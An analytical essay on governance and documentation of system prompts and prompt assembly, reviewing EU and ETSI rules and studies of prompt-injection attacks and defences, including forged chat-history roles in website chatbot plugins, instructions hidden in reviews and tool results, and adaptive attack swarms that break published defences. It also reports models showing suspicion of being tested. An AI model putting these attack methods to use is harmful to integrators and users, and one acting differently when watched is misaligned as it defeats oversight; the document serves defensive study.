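The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (July 2025) is a voluntary way for developers of general-purpose AI models to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its Safety and Security chapter applies only to developers of models with systemic risk, which include any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations.

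Under Measure 7.1 of the Code, these developers write a Model Report that describes how they intend the model to operate. The report must cover the model's principles, how it should prioritize different kinds of principles and instructions, the topics it should refuse, and the system prompt. Developers send the report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. *Prompt Governance?*, by Neumann and colleagues, adds that the Code also says the teams evaluating the model should receive the specification, including the system prompt. Of these rules, only this one is designed to give testers a system prompt, and the public still does not see it.

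The Code does not say which system prompt it means when a developer uses several. Chan argues it must mean the prompts of all the developer's own products that use the model, including the website, the apps and the API, because the AI Office could not judge from only one of them whether the developer's safeguards suit the risks. For example, Grok 4's chat prompt contains a safeguard against political manipulation that its API prompt lacks. Chan thinks the Code does not generally cover prompts written by integrators, because the model's developer cannot foresee them. This is one policy researcher's reading, and the AI Office may disagree.

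Chan also suggests comparing the prompts in a report with those that outsiders have extracted, to check whether the submitted prompts are in use. If Anthropic submitted only the text it publishes for Claude, Patsakis's figures suggest that the comparison would show a gap of about 17,000 words.

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later, including by requesting information and access to models. Developers that have not signed the Code must explain how they comply in some other way, for instance by comparing their own measures with the Code's.

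Article 53(1)(b) of the Act also requires the developer of a general-purpose model to give documentation to integrators, the companies that intend to build the model into their own AI systems. The Code's Transparency chapter provides a standard form for documenting a model. The European Commission's *Code of Practice* (2025) explains that national authorities may also need this information, for example to check a high-risk system whose maker did not develop the underlying model. Anyone who receives information from the form must keep it confidential, including any trade secrets. An integrator might therefore learn something useful about a model and be unable to share it with an outside researcher.

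### The ETSI standard

*Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223), which the European standards organisation ETSI adopted in December 2025, is the only one of these documents written mainly for security. It follows the voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*, which the UK government published in January 2025 to help create an international standard. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse the ETSI standard.

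Principle 8, "Document data, models and prompts", requires developers to keep records but not to share them. In ETSI's drafting rules, "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation and "can" a possibility. Developers *shall* document the system's design and keep an audit trail of it. They *should* make that documentation available to the operators who deploy the system. They *should* also keep a log of changes to system prompts and other configuration that affects how the system works, and they *can* show this log to operators and end users.

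Principle 8 only recommends recording when prompts change, but an earlier clause says that developers shall keep an audit trail that includes the "lifecycle management" of a system's prompts. It is hard to see how they could do that without recording these changes, so the prompt log may in effect be required.

Two other clauses require developers to share information. If a developer cannot resolve a security threat, it must tell operators, who must tell their users. Indirect prompt injection is probably such a threat, if David C is right to doubt that it can be fixed completely. When the developer and the operator are separate companies, the developer must also give the operator all the information it needs to guide users on integrating and configuring the system. An integrator could argue that this includes how the platform treats uploaded files. The developer could answer that a list of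 accepted file types is enough, and the standard does not settle the point.

ETSI also recommends that companies use independent security testers, without specifying what the testers should receive.

### How much prompt text reveals about behaviour

These rules rest on the assumption that a system prompt is worth inspecting. Neumann and colleagues reviewed the literature from 2022 to 2025 to find out how far research supports this. They narrowed 923 records to 287 papers and collected the papers' claims about what system-level instructions can or cannot achieve. They sorted the claims into eight goals, such as security, stability and alignment with the values of the people involved, and found contradictions throughout.

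On security, some papers report that defensive prompts block a significant share of malicious inputs, while others describe system prompts as a means of attack. On stability, some find that an instruction hierarchy keeps a model's behaviour consistent, while others find that models resolve conflicts between instructions with only moderate accuracy and sometimes follow the lower-priority instruction more reliably. The review collects these claims without repeating the experiments. It shows that the literature is divided, but some papers may disagree only because they tested different models.

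Neumann and colleagues warn of a "compliance illusion", in which a system prompt appears to follow a principle but the product behaves otherwise. A company could satisfy a disclosure rule with a carefully worded prompt that has little effect. The researchers recommend using the text as a starting point for evaluation and also testing the system's behaviour. By that standard, the American memorandum falls short because it has no provision for testing what a disclosed prompt does. The European Code does better because, under it, people testing the model receive the prompt.

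They also identify two gaps in the Code. First, it does not require developers to keep versions of their prompts, log changes or repeat an evaluation when a prompt changes. At the pace of xAI's edits in July 2025, the prompt in a Model Report could be out of date within days. ETSI's change log would fill part of this gap for companies that follow the recommendation. Second, the Code treats the system prompt as a single text rather than layers of instructions from several companies. Even on Chan's broad reading, the AI Office would see only the model developer's own prompts.

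The search found eight government documents that discuss system prompts in substance. Besides the American and European ones, they include Britain's *Data and AI Ethics Framework*, which since December 2025 has included instructions for public-sector projects to document their system prompts and make sure operators understand how the system works. A draft guide from Singapore proposes testing how system prompts affect behaviour such as disclosing data.

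The experiments on roles and placement give another reason for caution about prompt text. How a platform delivers an operator's policy to the model can change whether the model follows it, and someone who reads only the policy doesn't have that information.

### Whether any rule covers the assembly procedure

None of these rules mentions the order of the prompts and files, the role a file gets or the markers around it. The Code's glossary defines a system prompt as instructions and context that the model receives "before a user interaction begins", which leaves out a file that the user uploads later. A regulator or a customer could still argue that some broader provisions cover the assembly procedure.

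| Provision | Who informs whom | Wording that might apply | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure 10.1 of the EU Code | Model developer informs the AI Office | A description of how the model is integrated into AI systems | Commitment by signatories |
| Article 53(1)(b) and Annex XII of the AI Act | Model developer informs companies building on the model | The format of inputs and the technical means needed for integration | Legal duty |
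| Principle 8 of the ETSI standard | Developer informs operators | System design and "other model configuration" | Records required, sharing recommended |
| American procurement memorandum | Vendor informs the purchasing agency | Filters and other controls added to a model | At the agency's discretion |

Measure 10.1 has the most promising wording. Chan cites it as a fallback that the AI Office could use to ask for system prompts, arguing that a "detailed description" of how a model is integrated probably includes them. The argument is at least as strong for the assembly procedure, which is a large part of integrating a model into a chat assistant. However, the AI Office would have to ask for that level of detail, and integrators and the public would not see the answer.

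Annex XII is weaker, even though it is the only provision in the table that imposes a legal duty towards integrators. A developer could describe the input format by listing accepted file types and size limits, as large companies' API documentation already does. The duty also concerns the model, whereas the assembly procedure usually belongs to the product built around it. The Code's Safety and Security chapter is also meant for providers of models, not of AI systems, although it recognises that a risk assessment should take the surrounding system into account.

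The ETSI standard fits the assembly procedure best because it covers systems as well as models. A platform that moved uploaded files from the user's message to a tool result would be making a configuration change that affects how the system works. Under Principle 8, it should log that change, and it could show the log to its customers.

Integrators can therefore at least argue that the AI Act and the ETSI standard entitle them to such documentation. Researchers who test a product on their own initiative, as Lian and colleagues did, have no claim to it under any of these provisions.

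## How documentation would help companies that build on a platform

A shop that adds a chatbot to its website controls much of what the model receives. It writes a system prompt, chooses the documents or web pages the chatbot can search, and usually stores the conversation and resends it with each new question. It also assigns a role to each piece. The platform then converts files, applies the chat template, and may add filters and text of its own.

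Companies can sometimes find signs of that extra text in their bills. In *Forty Questions*, Parikh (2026) asked a large panel of models for today's date through OpenRouter, without a system prompt. The question was billed as 12 input tokens on GPT-4o and 1,247 on Grok 4.7. The extra tokens on Grok were the same for every message, so they are probably a fixed block of text, but Parikh could not see what it contained or tell whether xAI or OpenRouter had added it. GPT-5.5 and three other OpenAI models gave the correct date although the question was billed as only 11 tokens, so the date reached them in some way that the bill did not show.

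An integrator has to make assumptions about the parts of the model's input that it can't see, and about how the model will treat the parts it sends. For example, it might assume that the model can tell a customer review from the shop's own rules even if both arrive in the system prompt, or that earlier messages labelled "assistant" really came from the assistant.

### What the plugin study found

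Kaya and colleagues, whose experiments on roles appear above, also studied how 17 chatbot plugins work on real websites. Seven are for WordPress, and ten are commercial products that work on any site. They found these plugins on 10,417 websites in a web archive from August 2024 and on 17,474 in April 2025, including sites of universities, local governments and airports. They installed each plugin on their own test site and read the traffic between the browser and the chatbot.

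Eight of the plugins, used by about 8,000 sites, had the visitor's browser send some or all of the conversation history with each new message. The plugins passed this history to the model without checking it, so a visitor could alter it before sending it. All eight let visitors insert fake assistant messages, and seven also let them add messages in the system role. None of the plugins' dashboards showed the forgeries to the website's owner.

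To measure the effect, the researchers built a replica of a shop's chatbot and attacked it through different message roles. They tried to make it reveal its system prompt, write computer code (which a sales assistant has no reason to do), and use its notification tool to post an attacker's link to a company-wide Slack channel. The table covers the five OpenAI models, the only models tested that accept extra system messages. Each cell adds up the results for three system prompts of varying strictness.

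| Attacker's aim | Forged system message | Forged assistant message | Ordinary user message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reveal the system prompt | 87 of 150 | 46 of 150 | 6 of 150 |
| Write code | 92 of 150 | 37 of 150 | 0 of 150 |
| Misuse the notification tool | 65 of 150 | 37 of 150 | 2 of 150 |

A plugin that kept the history on its own server would limit attackers to ordinary user messages, shown in the last column. For these models, that would stop nearly all the attacks. It would not protect the notification tool on the three Gemini models, which misused the tool in every attempt made this way. All the models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

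Kaya and colleagues also tried the forgery on 300 live sites that used the most popular plugin. Asking for the system prompt worked on 1% of them, while a forged system message worked on 56% and a forged assistant message on 55%. The researchers did not have the real prompts to compare with the replies, so they counted a success when a reply contained at least three sentences that read like a system prompt.

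A second fault is in how plugins handle text from the website itself. Fifteen plugins can copy a site's pages, including customer reviews and comments, into the chatbot's knowledge base. Seven of them give the model this text in the system role, four in the assistant role and three in the user role. Only one uses the tool role, which was the safest in the researchers' tests, and it does so because it relies on OpenAI's own retrieval tool. For most of the commercial plugins, the researchers could find out the role only by asking the chatbot, so they may have misidentified a few.

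The researchers picked 100 online shops that used the most popular plugin and asked the chatbots about customers' complaints, without planting anything on the live sites. Thirteen chatbots gave details from reviews, so anyone able to post a review on those sites could add text to the model's input.

In October 2024, the researchers reported the history fault to the makers of all eight plugins, and four replied within three days. By December, the maker of the most popular plugin had moved the history to its own server and adopted stricter default prompts. The maker of the second most popular replied that some customers' workflows depend on changing messages. It left the fault in place but now logs a warning when it detects a forgery. The researchers also told these two makers about the risk from reviews, and neither had acted on it when the study came out.

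### Which faults documentation would have prevented

Better documentation from OpenAI would probably not have prevented the forged histories. Web developers have known for decades not to trust what a browser sends, and OpenAI had already explained that system messages outrank user messages. One maker did not fix the flaw even after the researchers explained it in writing. At most, a platform could have stated plainly that it does not check whether the model wrote the earlier "assistant" messages in a request.

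It is less clear whether documentation would have changed where plugin makers put website text. The rule that tool output has the least authority was public, and Kaya and colleagues take the placement as a sign that plugin makers don't understand language model security well. But they also suggest that some makers put the text in the system prompt on purpose, to make sure the model used it. A page explaining where to put retrieved text, and how much riskier the other places are, might have changed that decision. Copying the OpenAI and Anthropic samples for PDFs would have helped little, because they use the user's message, which was about as risky overall as the system prompt in Kaya's tests.

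Plugin makers should have written the most useful missing document, since the plugin is the platform that shop owners use. An owner who clicks a button to import the site's pages cannot easily learn that this also imports the reviews, or that the model may receive them as system instructions. Only two of the fifteen plugins show the retrieved text in their dashboards. A sentence or two explaining how the plugin handles reviews would let owners leave out the pages that contain them, and having to write it might also have led plugin makers to reconsider the practice.

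| Fault | Would documentation have prevented it? |
|---|---|
| Plugin accepts a history that visitors can alter | Probably not, because the makers could have known better |
| Plugin puts website text in the system role | Perhaps, if the model's provider had explained the risks of each placement |
| Shop owner unknowingly imports reviews | Probably in some cases, if the plugin's maker had described what it copies |
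| Plugin exposes the owner's OpenAI access key to visitors (one plugin) | No, this is an ordinary programming error |

These are judgements about what the makers and owners would have done. The study does not compare integrators who had good documentation with those who didn't.

### The same model on different hosts

An integrator that uses an open-weight model can choose between many companies that host it. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, looked at 29 such companies, 24 of which offered at least one DeepSeek model. The hosts' list prices tended to stay close to the official ones, while speed, maximum input length and error handling varied more. The data comes from AI Ping, a service that the researchers' team runs. A difference in maximum input length can change an answer about a long report, since one host might accept the whole file and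 another might not.

Differences in prompt composition can do more damage, as a contributor to vLLM found with Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* reports the contributor's results on Moonshot's own test of 4,000 requests, many of which require the model to call a tool. The model made 1,286 valid tool calls on Moonshot's API but only 218 on vLLM.

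The main cause was a missing marker at the end of the prompt. K2's chat template adds this marker, which prompts the model to start its reply, only if the software running the model turns on a setting. As a security precaution, vLLM passes on only the settings that a template's code declares. K2's code accepted the setting without declaring it, so vLLM dropped it without an error. Without the marker, the model often continued the text instead of answering. In a second fault, vLLM converted empty messages into a small data structure, which the template printed into the prompt as if someone had written it.

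After Moonshot corrected the template, the number of valid calls rose to about 1,000. Some of the remaining gap came from steps that Moonshot's API performs and plain vLLM doesn't. The API renames old tool calls in the conversation to match the format K2 expects. It also stops the model from calling any tool that the current request does not offer. A company that tested its product on Moonshot's API and then moved to a cheaper host could lose that restriction without knowing its product relied on it.

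Moonshot AI now publishes tests that help others find such problems. *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, published with Kimi K2.6, reports "widespread" differences between Moonshot's own API and other hosts but gives no figures for individual hosts. Moonshot traced many of the earlier complaints to the settings that control how randomly a model picks its words, which have nothing to do with prompt composition. The company sells access to Kimi, so it has a reason to make its competitors look bad, but anyone can repeat most of the tests. The full set takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight processors each.

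The tests work because Moonshot publishes reference results. EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier* explains that the tool-calling test sends Moonshot's prompts to a host and compares the replies with Moonshot's, including whether the model called a tool and what it sent to the tool. Without the reference results, an integrator that got 218 valid calls might conclude that K2 is bad at using tools.

A published chat template can also serve as a reference for checking a host. In *AgentProv*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran messages through a model's official template on their own computer and compared the token counts with those the host reported. Of 75 endpoints (each a model as offered by one host) on OpenRouter, 44% did not match the template. If the host's count is too high for every message, that suggests the host has added a system prompt, but it doesn't reveal the prompt's text.

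Parikh compared hosts of the same model and found that 19 of 95 endpoints billed for more input than usual. Fifteen of the 19 still answered like the advertised model, so added text or a different template probably explains the extra input. One of the others was sold as Llama 4 Maverick, but its output identified it as Gemma 4, and it billed exactly as many tokens as Gemma 4 would. The host replied that it was serving Meta's official release of Maverick but did not address the token counts. By 20 October 2026, OpenRouter no longer listed the endpoint.

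Hosts have their own reason to document what they add. Wang and colleagues changed only the system message on five models, then ran an existing test for substituted models, which compares the text of replies. The test wrongly reported a different model in 10 of 15 cases. In three of these, the added system message was a single space. A host that inserts a harmless default prompt without disclosing it could therefore be accused of fraud. Wang and colleagues' own test, based on which tools a model tends to select, made only one such mistake. They still advise auditors to read its results alongside documentation of how the host runs the model.

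These checks are much harder on a closed model. Nobody outside the company can say whether 1,247 tokens is the correct count for Grok 4.7, because they have no public template to check the count against.

### Decisions that depend on documentation

An integrator first has to decide where to put text it does not trust. Kaya's results favour the tool role, but the integrator also needs to know whether the platform keeps that role when it passes the text to the model, and whether it treats message markers inside the text as ordinary characters. Zhan and colleagues showed that common software often does not. An integrator that can't find out should probably strip the markers itself, which takes little work.

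An integrator also has to decide whether to build its own filter for hidden instructions. Suppose a platform scans user messages for them but not tool results. If the integrator moved customer reviews from the user's message to a tool result, the model would be less likely to obey instructions hidden in the reviews, but the filter would no longer scan them. It is not publicly known whether any large platform works like this. If the platform documented which parts of the input its filter covers, the integrator would know whether it needed its own.

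The last decision is when to test again. A product that resisted an attack in March may not resist it in June if the platform has since changed its default prompt or its handling of files, and the integrator has no particular reason to retest unless the platform announces the change. Parikh offers a partial substitute for such announcements. Models tend to give characteristic one-word answers to requests such as "Name a bird", and 40 such answers identified the right model out of 94 in 92.5% of cases. An integrator could ask these questions every week for very little money. This would often catch a substituted model, but it would probably miss a change in the role given to uploaded files, since none of the questions involves a file.

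Testing once is also risky when a service chooses which host runs the model. While the suspect Maverick endpoint was still listed, Parikh sent ten requests for Maverick without naming a host, and four of the responses had Gemma 4's token counts. A company building on the service could have tested one model and served its customers another.

### Secure defaults as an alternative

A sceptic might object that hardly any integrators would read such documentation, and that platforms should instead make the safe choice automatic. Findings by Kaya and colleagues give this objection considerable support. Of the system prompts they extracted from 219 live chatbots, 31% were exact copies of a template. In a separate check of 162 sites with a visible chatbot, 37 of the chatbots did not work, 13 of them because the owner had run out of OpenAI credit. Owners who haven't noticed that their chatbot has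 stopped working are unlikely to study how its prompts are put together.

Defaults also reach people who don't read documentation. When the most popular plugin moved its history to the server, the owners of thousands of sites got the protection without needing to understand the problem. The one plugin that put website text in the tool role did so because OpenAI's retrieval tool does. When Kaya and colleagues had a language model add explicit rules against misuse to the plugins' default tool instructions, attack success fell by 40–75%, although they did not test attackers who adapt to the new rules. By contrast, two plugin makers did nothing after receiving a direct warning about reviews, which suggests that a page of documentation might also be ignored.

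I expect a safe default to help the owner of a small shop far more than documentation would. But a default protects only against certain attacks, and whoever builds on it needs to know which. The Anthropic and Gemini APIs, for example, accept only one system message and usually return an error if a plugin sends another. This blocks forged system messages but not forged assistant messages, which made Claude Sonnet 4 misuse the notification tool in all 30 attempts, compared with none of 30 through the user role. A plugin maker who took the error as proof that the API checks the conversation history would have left the chatbot open to attack.

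Defaults can also disappear when an integrator changes something else. Parikh found that one company hosting Kimi K2.5 seems to add a short prompt only if the customer sends none. Two other endpoints kept their extra text whatever the customer sent. Nobody outside the companies knows what these prompts contain. If the first company's prompt included a warning about untrusted documents, a customer would remove the warning by adding a system prompt.

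In the vLLM case, by contrast, the secure default itself caused the failure. Treating unknown settings with caution was right, and Moonshot fixed the problem by declaring the relevant setting in a form that vLLM could read. That declaration is a small piece of documentation written for a program, and secure interfaces need such descriptions to work.

Documentation could help many websites even if only a few developers read it. The 17 plugins in Kaya's study served more than 17,000 websites by April 2025, so their developers could set safer defaults for all of those sites if they knew exactly what the platform guarantees.

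## How documentation would help independent tests of defences

If an outside tester uploads a file with a hidden instruction and gets back a normal summary, the tester knows that the attack failed, but not whether the model, the way the platform composed the prompt or a filter stopped it.

An invented example shows why the cause matters. Suppose a platform's engineers run the same attacks in four arrangements, 200 times in each:

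| | No filter | Filter on |
|---|---|---|
| File in the user's message | 60 successes (30%) | 18 successes (9%) |
| File as a tool result | 24 successes (12%) | 6 successes (3%) |

The platform releases the version with both defences. An independent evaluator runs the same 200 attacks on it and also finds that 3% succeed. The evaluator can fairly report that the product resists these attacks, but cannot tell that the model alone follows the hidden instruction 30% of the time, because a more resistant model with no defences could produce the same result. An integrator who read the report, chose the same model, pasted documents into the user's message and ran no filter would face ten times the reported rate.

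The evaluator also cannot work out what each defence contributes, whereas the engineers know that moving the file to a tool result prevents 60% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed and that the filter prevents 70%. If the two worked independently, 30% × 0.4 × 0.3 = 3.6% of attacks would still succeed, which is close to the 3% the engineers measured. Neither defence makes the other redundant, so the platform has a reason to keep both. The engineers can also estimate that the success rate would rise to about 12% if attackers learned to get past the filter, because the file's role would still offer some protection.

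Documentation would show which arrangement the 3% belongs to. It would not supply the three missing figures, but the evaluator could then try to rebuild the other arrangements and measure them. For instance, if the platform also sold the model through an API without the filter, the evaluator could fill in the left-hand column by sending the file once in a user message and once as a tool result.

Published tests run into the same difficulty. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) tested ten defences against a fixed set of injected instructions. On Claude Haiku 4.5, the instructions succeeded only 0.3% of the time with no defence, so every defence seemed to work. They noticed the low success rate without a defence because they could run the model that way, which someone testing a finished product usually can't do.

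The effect of defences outside the model is harder to measure for Gemini 3.6 Flash. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports two tests in which GLM-5.3, another company's model, wrote the injections. With Google's defences outside the model switched off, the attack succeeded in about 89% of scenarios within 150 queries. With those defences on, it succeeded in 6 of 80 scenarios within 25 queries. Because the second test also used different scenarios and fewer queries, these figures do not isolate what Google's filters contribute, even though the researchers work at Google DeepMind.

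A model may also refuse an injected instruction because the action looks harmful, without noticing that the instruction came from an untrusted source. Kurakin and colleagues avoided this problem in their main test by planting harmless instructions. In one scenario, the user books a tutoring session and the booking tool's reply contains an instruction to record someone's blood pressure. A model that complies has failed to respect the hierarchy of roles, regardless of what it has learned about security.

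A model can also look safe because it lacks skill. Hong and colleagues, who study jailbreaks, found that some attacks failed because the model could not carry out the disguised request. They argue that an attack success rate applies to the whole configuration of model, attack, defence, prompt sample and method of judging replies. When a platform does not describe its defences, an outsider can report only part of that configuration.

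### How many attempts a test needs

Suppose a product's true attack success rate is *p*, and a tester makes *n* independent attempts with attacks drawn at random from one set. The chance that every attempt fails is (1 − p)^n. Setting this chance to 5% gives the 95% upper bound on the success rate after a test with no successes:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For four attempts the bound is about 53%, so a product that stops four attacks out of four might still fail to stop half of the attacks in the set. For 300 attempts the bound is about 1%.

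In Lian's study, ChatGPT 4o and Claude Sonnet 4 resisted all four instructions. The 53% figure is only a rough guide to how much this result shows, because the instructions had four different aims and were not randomly sampled. It does suggest that resisting every instruction in such a small test is weak evidence of a strong defence.

Telling two defences apart takes many more trials. In the invented example, the tool role alone leaves 24 successes and the filter alone leaves 18. Chance could easily produce that difference with 200 trials each. An evaluator who wanted an 80% chance of detecting a true gap between 12% and 9% would need roughly 1,600 trials for each arrangement.

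These calculations also hold only if the product stays the same throughout the test. If the platform changes its prompt composition halfway through 300 failed attempts, the evaluator has in effect tested two products 150 times each, and the bound for each is about 2%. Unless the platform announces the change, the evaluator would report a bound of 1% for a single product.

Repeat tests are even harder to interpret. Suppose the evaluator tests the invented product again three months later and gets 20 successes in 200 attempts, or 10%. The platform may have removed the filter, which would give about 12%, or moved the file back to the user's message, which would give about 9%. The result fits either explanation, and a new version of the model could also produce it. A dated log of changes would narrow the possibilities, though it could not prove which change was responsible.

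A recent Anthropic release shows that filters can change along with a model. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), the safety classifiers on Claude Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests in early testing than those on Fable 5.1. Anthropic considers the new safeguards just as robust. When Fable blocks a cybersecurity request, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. These classifiers target hacking and biology requests, not instructions hidden in files, but a tester who scored every reply to a hacking-related prompt as Fable's would mix results from two models. Outsiders can correct for the substitution because Anthropic disclosed it.

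### Attackers who adapt

A bound of 1% applies only to the set of attacks the tester drew from. A real attacker whose first instruction fails can write another, and can design it to evade whatever defence seems to have blocked the first. Security researchers call this an adaptive attack.

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The reported attack success rates for most of these defences were near zero. The researchers used several methods, including automated search, reinforcement learning and an online contest with more than 500 participants, and exceeded 90% success against most of the defences.

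Two of the 12 defences were spotlighting and sandwiching, the marking and repetition methods described earlier. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of tasks for AI agents, fixed attacks succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time. An automated search that revised its attacks after each failure succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. Participants in the contest also found 265 successful attacks on spotlighting and 178 on sandwiching. Some attacks on sandwiching made the malicious step look like part of the user's task, so repeating the task did not help.

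A US government test found a similar gap. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, while the strongest attack the testers developed for the model succeeded 81% of the time, according to tairc's *Prompt Injection Testing Without Publishing a Misuse Manual*.

Nasr and colleagues put no tight limit on computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken at all, so their success rates do not predict what an ordinary attacker would achieve in an afternoon. They also assume, as security researchers usually do, that the attacker knows how the system works. Without that assumption, a test may not measure the strength of the defence, because an attack may fail only because the attacker does not know the design.

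An outside evaluator of a commercial assistant can't run this kind of test properly, because they don't know how the assistant works either. Even if the evaluator's attacks fail, an attacker who has learned the design from a leak or a former employee might still succeed. This is a good reason to give evaluators the assembly procedure, even if the public never sees it.

Kurakin's study, from November 2026, gives more recent figures. The researchers wrote 100 scenarios in which a model uses tools to complete a user's task, and planted an instruction in the last tool's reply. The attacker was a swarm of 16 AI agents in eight teams. Each agent could test 20 candidate instructions per scenario, for a total of up to 320 queries. The agents could see the best candidates so far and share notes. An attack counted as successful only if the model called the attacker's chosen tool with almost exactly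 the right details.

The table shows the share of scenarios in which each model resisted every attempt by the strongest version of the swarm, which ran on Gemini 4 Argon.

| Model under attack | Resisted the first 150 queries | Resisted the full budget |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 31% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 3% | 1% |
| Kimi K3 | 5% | 1% |
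| GLM-5.3 | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 1% | 1% |

Gemini 4 Argon was by far the most robust, but the swarm still beat it in a third of the scenarios. These figures are success rates per scenario, and the rate per attempt can be far lower. If each attempt had an independent 0.13% chance of success, an attacker with 320 tries would succeed in about 34% of scenarios. The swarm's attempts were not independent, because the agents learned from one another, but the example shows that even a per-attempt success rate below 1% may offer little protection against a persistent attacker.

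The result also depended heavily on the attacking model. When the swarm ran on weaker Gemini models, it broke Argon in at most about 1% of scenarios within 150 queries. An evaluator who could afford only a weaker model might have concluded that Argon was practically immune.

Kurakin and colleagues had trouble comparing their attack with earlier ones. Most researchers who build adaptive attacks keep the code or the attacking model private to prevent misuse, so others cannot rerun the attacks when a new model comes out. The one reproducible open-source attacker they found succeeded in 2 of 80 scenarios against Gemini 3.6 Flash with Google's outside defences on, while their own succeeded in 6. Documentation of how platforms compose prompts would not solve this problem, because researchers would still lack the code or the model needed to rerun the private attacks.

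### Testing without inside knowledge

Some adaptive attacks need no knowledge of the system. Geng and colleagues built one into PIArena, their test platform. A language model rewrites an injected instruction in ten styles, and the program tries each version. If all of them fail, the program makes detected versions less conspicuous and ignored ones more forceful. When it cannot determine what happened, it prompts the language model to guess.

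Without any defence, this adaptive attack succeeded 99% of the time on average against a small open-weight model, compared with 56% for the plain instruction. PISanitizer, a defence that cleans the text before the model receives it, reduced the plain instruction's success rate to 11% but the adaptive attack's only to 86%. One detector stopped nearly all attacks, but it also rejected so many harmless documents that the system's score on ordinary tasks fell from 74% to 15%.

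The program works best when it can tell whether a filter caught the instruction or the model ignored it. This is easy if the filter triggers a fixed refusal, but hard if the filter silently removes the text.

AutoDojo, by Ma and colleagues, gives its attacker even less information. The attacker doesn't know which defence is running or what users will ask, and learns only how often an injected instruction succeeds. A thief who redirects payments, for example, could count the payments that arrive but not the failed attempts. A language model uses the results so far to infer the likely type of defence and writes a new instruction, up to six times.

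With GPT-4o mini, this was enough to raise the attack success rate against a filter called PIGuard from 0% to 28%. Against another filter, DataFilter, the rate rose from 13% to 33%. Two defences that track where information comes from, CaMeL and ROPE, can block such attacks whatever the wording, as long as their rules are correct. CaMeL gave the strongest protection overall but, on four of the five models, reduced the agent's performance on ordinary tasks more than any other defence.

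Ma and colleagues also found that the success of an attack depends partly on the user's request. With no defence, fixed attacks on GPT-4o mini succeeded 87.5% of the time when the user let outside content decide what to do, for example by asking the agent to complete a to-do list. For more specific requests, the rates were 64% and 43%. A tester who uses different requests on two products may therefore mistake the effect of the request for a difference between the products' defences.

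In both studies, the researchers had inside knowledge that the attacking program lacked. They installed the defences themselves, knew which one was running and could compare results with and without it. Geng and colleagues also chose how to compose the prompt, joining the instruction and the document into a single string. An outsider can use the same attacks to test a commercial product, but without this knowledge or control.

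| Question | Can testing from outside answer it? | What else would help |
|---|---|---|
| Does a given attack work on the product now? | Yes, with enough attempts | Nothing essential |
| Does one product resist the same attacks better than another? | Yes | Nothing essential |
| Can an attacker with a certain budget find something that works? | Yes, if the platform allows enough queries | A strong attacking model |
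| Did the model, the file's role or a filter stop the attack? | Seldom, unless a filter reveals itself | The assembly procedure, and a way to turn filters off |
| Would the same model resist the attack in another product? | No | The assembly procedures of both products, and further tests |
| Would an attacker who knows the design do better? | No | The assembly procedure |
| Why did the result change since the last test? | No, only that it changed | A dated log of changes |

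Someone deciding whether to use a particular assistant as it stands may need only the answers that outside testing can provide. An integrator, or a researcher who wants to learn which defences work, also needs answers that outside testing can't provide.

### What developers report about their own models

Developers can test their models with every filter on or off. What they publish seldom allows outsiders to make the same comparison.

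Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model did about as well as Claude Opus 5, or better, on every prompt injection test it includes. The same summary warns that the model is more likely than its predecessors to follow malicious instructions in at least some cases. Anthropic ran the agent tests in this part of the card without the additional safeguards it uses in production. If those tests include the injection tests, the results probably understate the protection that customers get. The summary doesn't give success rates for the comparison with Opus 5 or explain how Anthropic assembled the test prompts, so an outsider couldn't use it to repeat the comparison.

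Kurakin and colleagues cite Google's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon for the finding that recent Gemini models followed fewer than 1% of injections taken from a public contest. Those were transfer attacks, written against other models and replayed by Google. In Kurakin's own test, the swarm beat Argon in 34% of scenarios. Both figures can be right, because the swarm was persistent and adapted its attacks. Kurakin's figure is easier to interpret, since the study specifies that the injected text came in a tool result and that the outside filters were off, but it does not show what the Gemini app does with an uploaded PDF.

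In a test run outside OpenAI, Geng and colleagues found that GPT-5 followed a plain injected instruction in 70% of cases, compared with 31% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 83% for Gemini 3 Pro. They describe GPT-5 as having several layers of defence, but readers cannot tell from the 70% figure whether any of those layers was active in the test or which of them failed. All three developers have since released newer models.

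These results do not rank the three companies, because Anthropic compares two of its own models, Google replays old attacks, and the OpenAI figure comes from an outside test of an older model. Such reports would be much easier to compare if they included the role and position of the injected text, the filters that were running, and the number of attempts the attacker had.

Help Net Security reports that Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 expressed suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model, which Anthropic says makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. Outside testers may make this problem worse if their prompts don't look like the product's. Knowing the real format would let them imitate it more closely, which might reduce the suspicion, though that is a guess.

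### Access, permission and money

One objection is that testers need other things more than documents: accounts that allow thousands of queries, permission to attack a live service, and money. There is good evidence for this. In Kurakin's study, a single pairing of attacker and target could use up to 32,000 queries, and a product that looked immune to a weaker attacking model failed in 13% of scenarios against a stronger one. AutoDojo broke several defences without any information about them.

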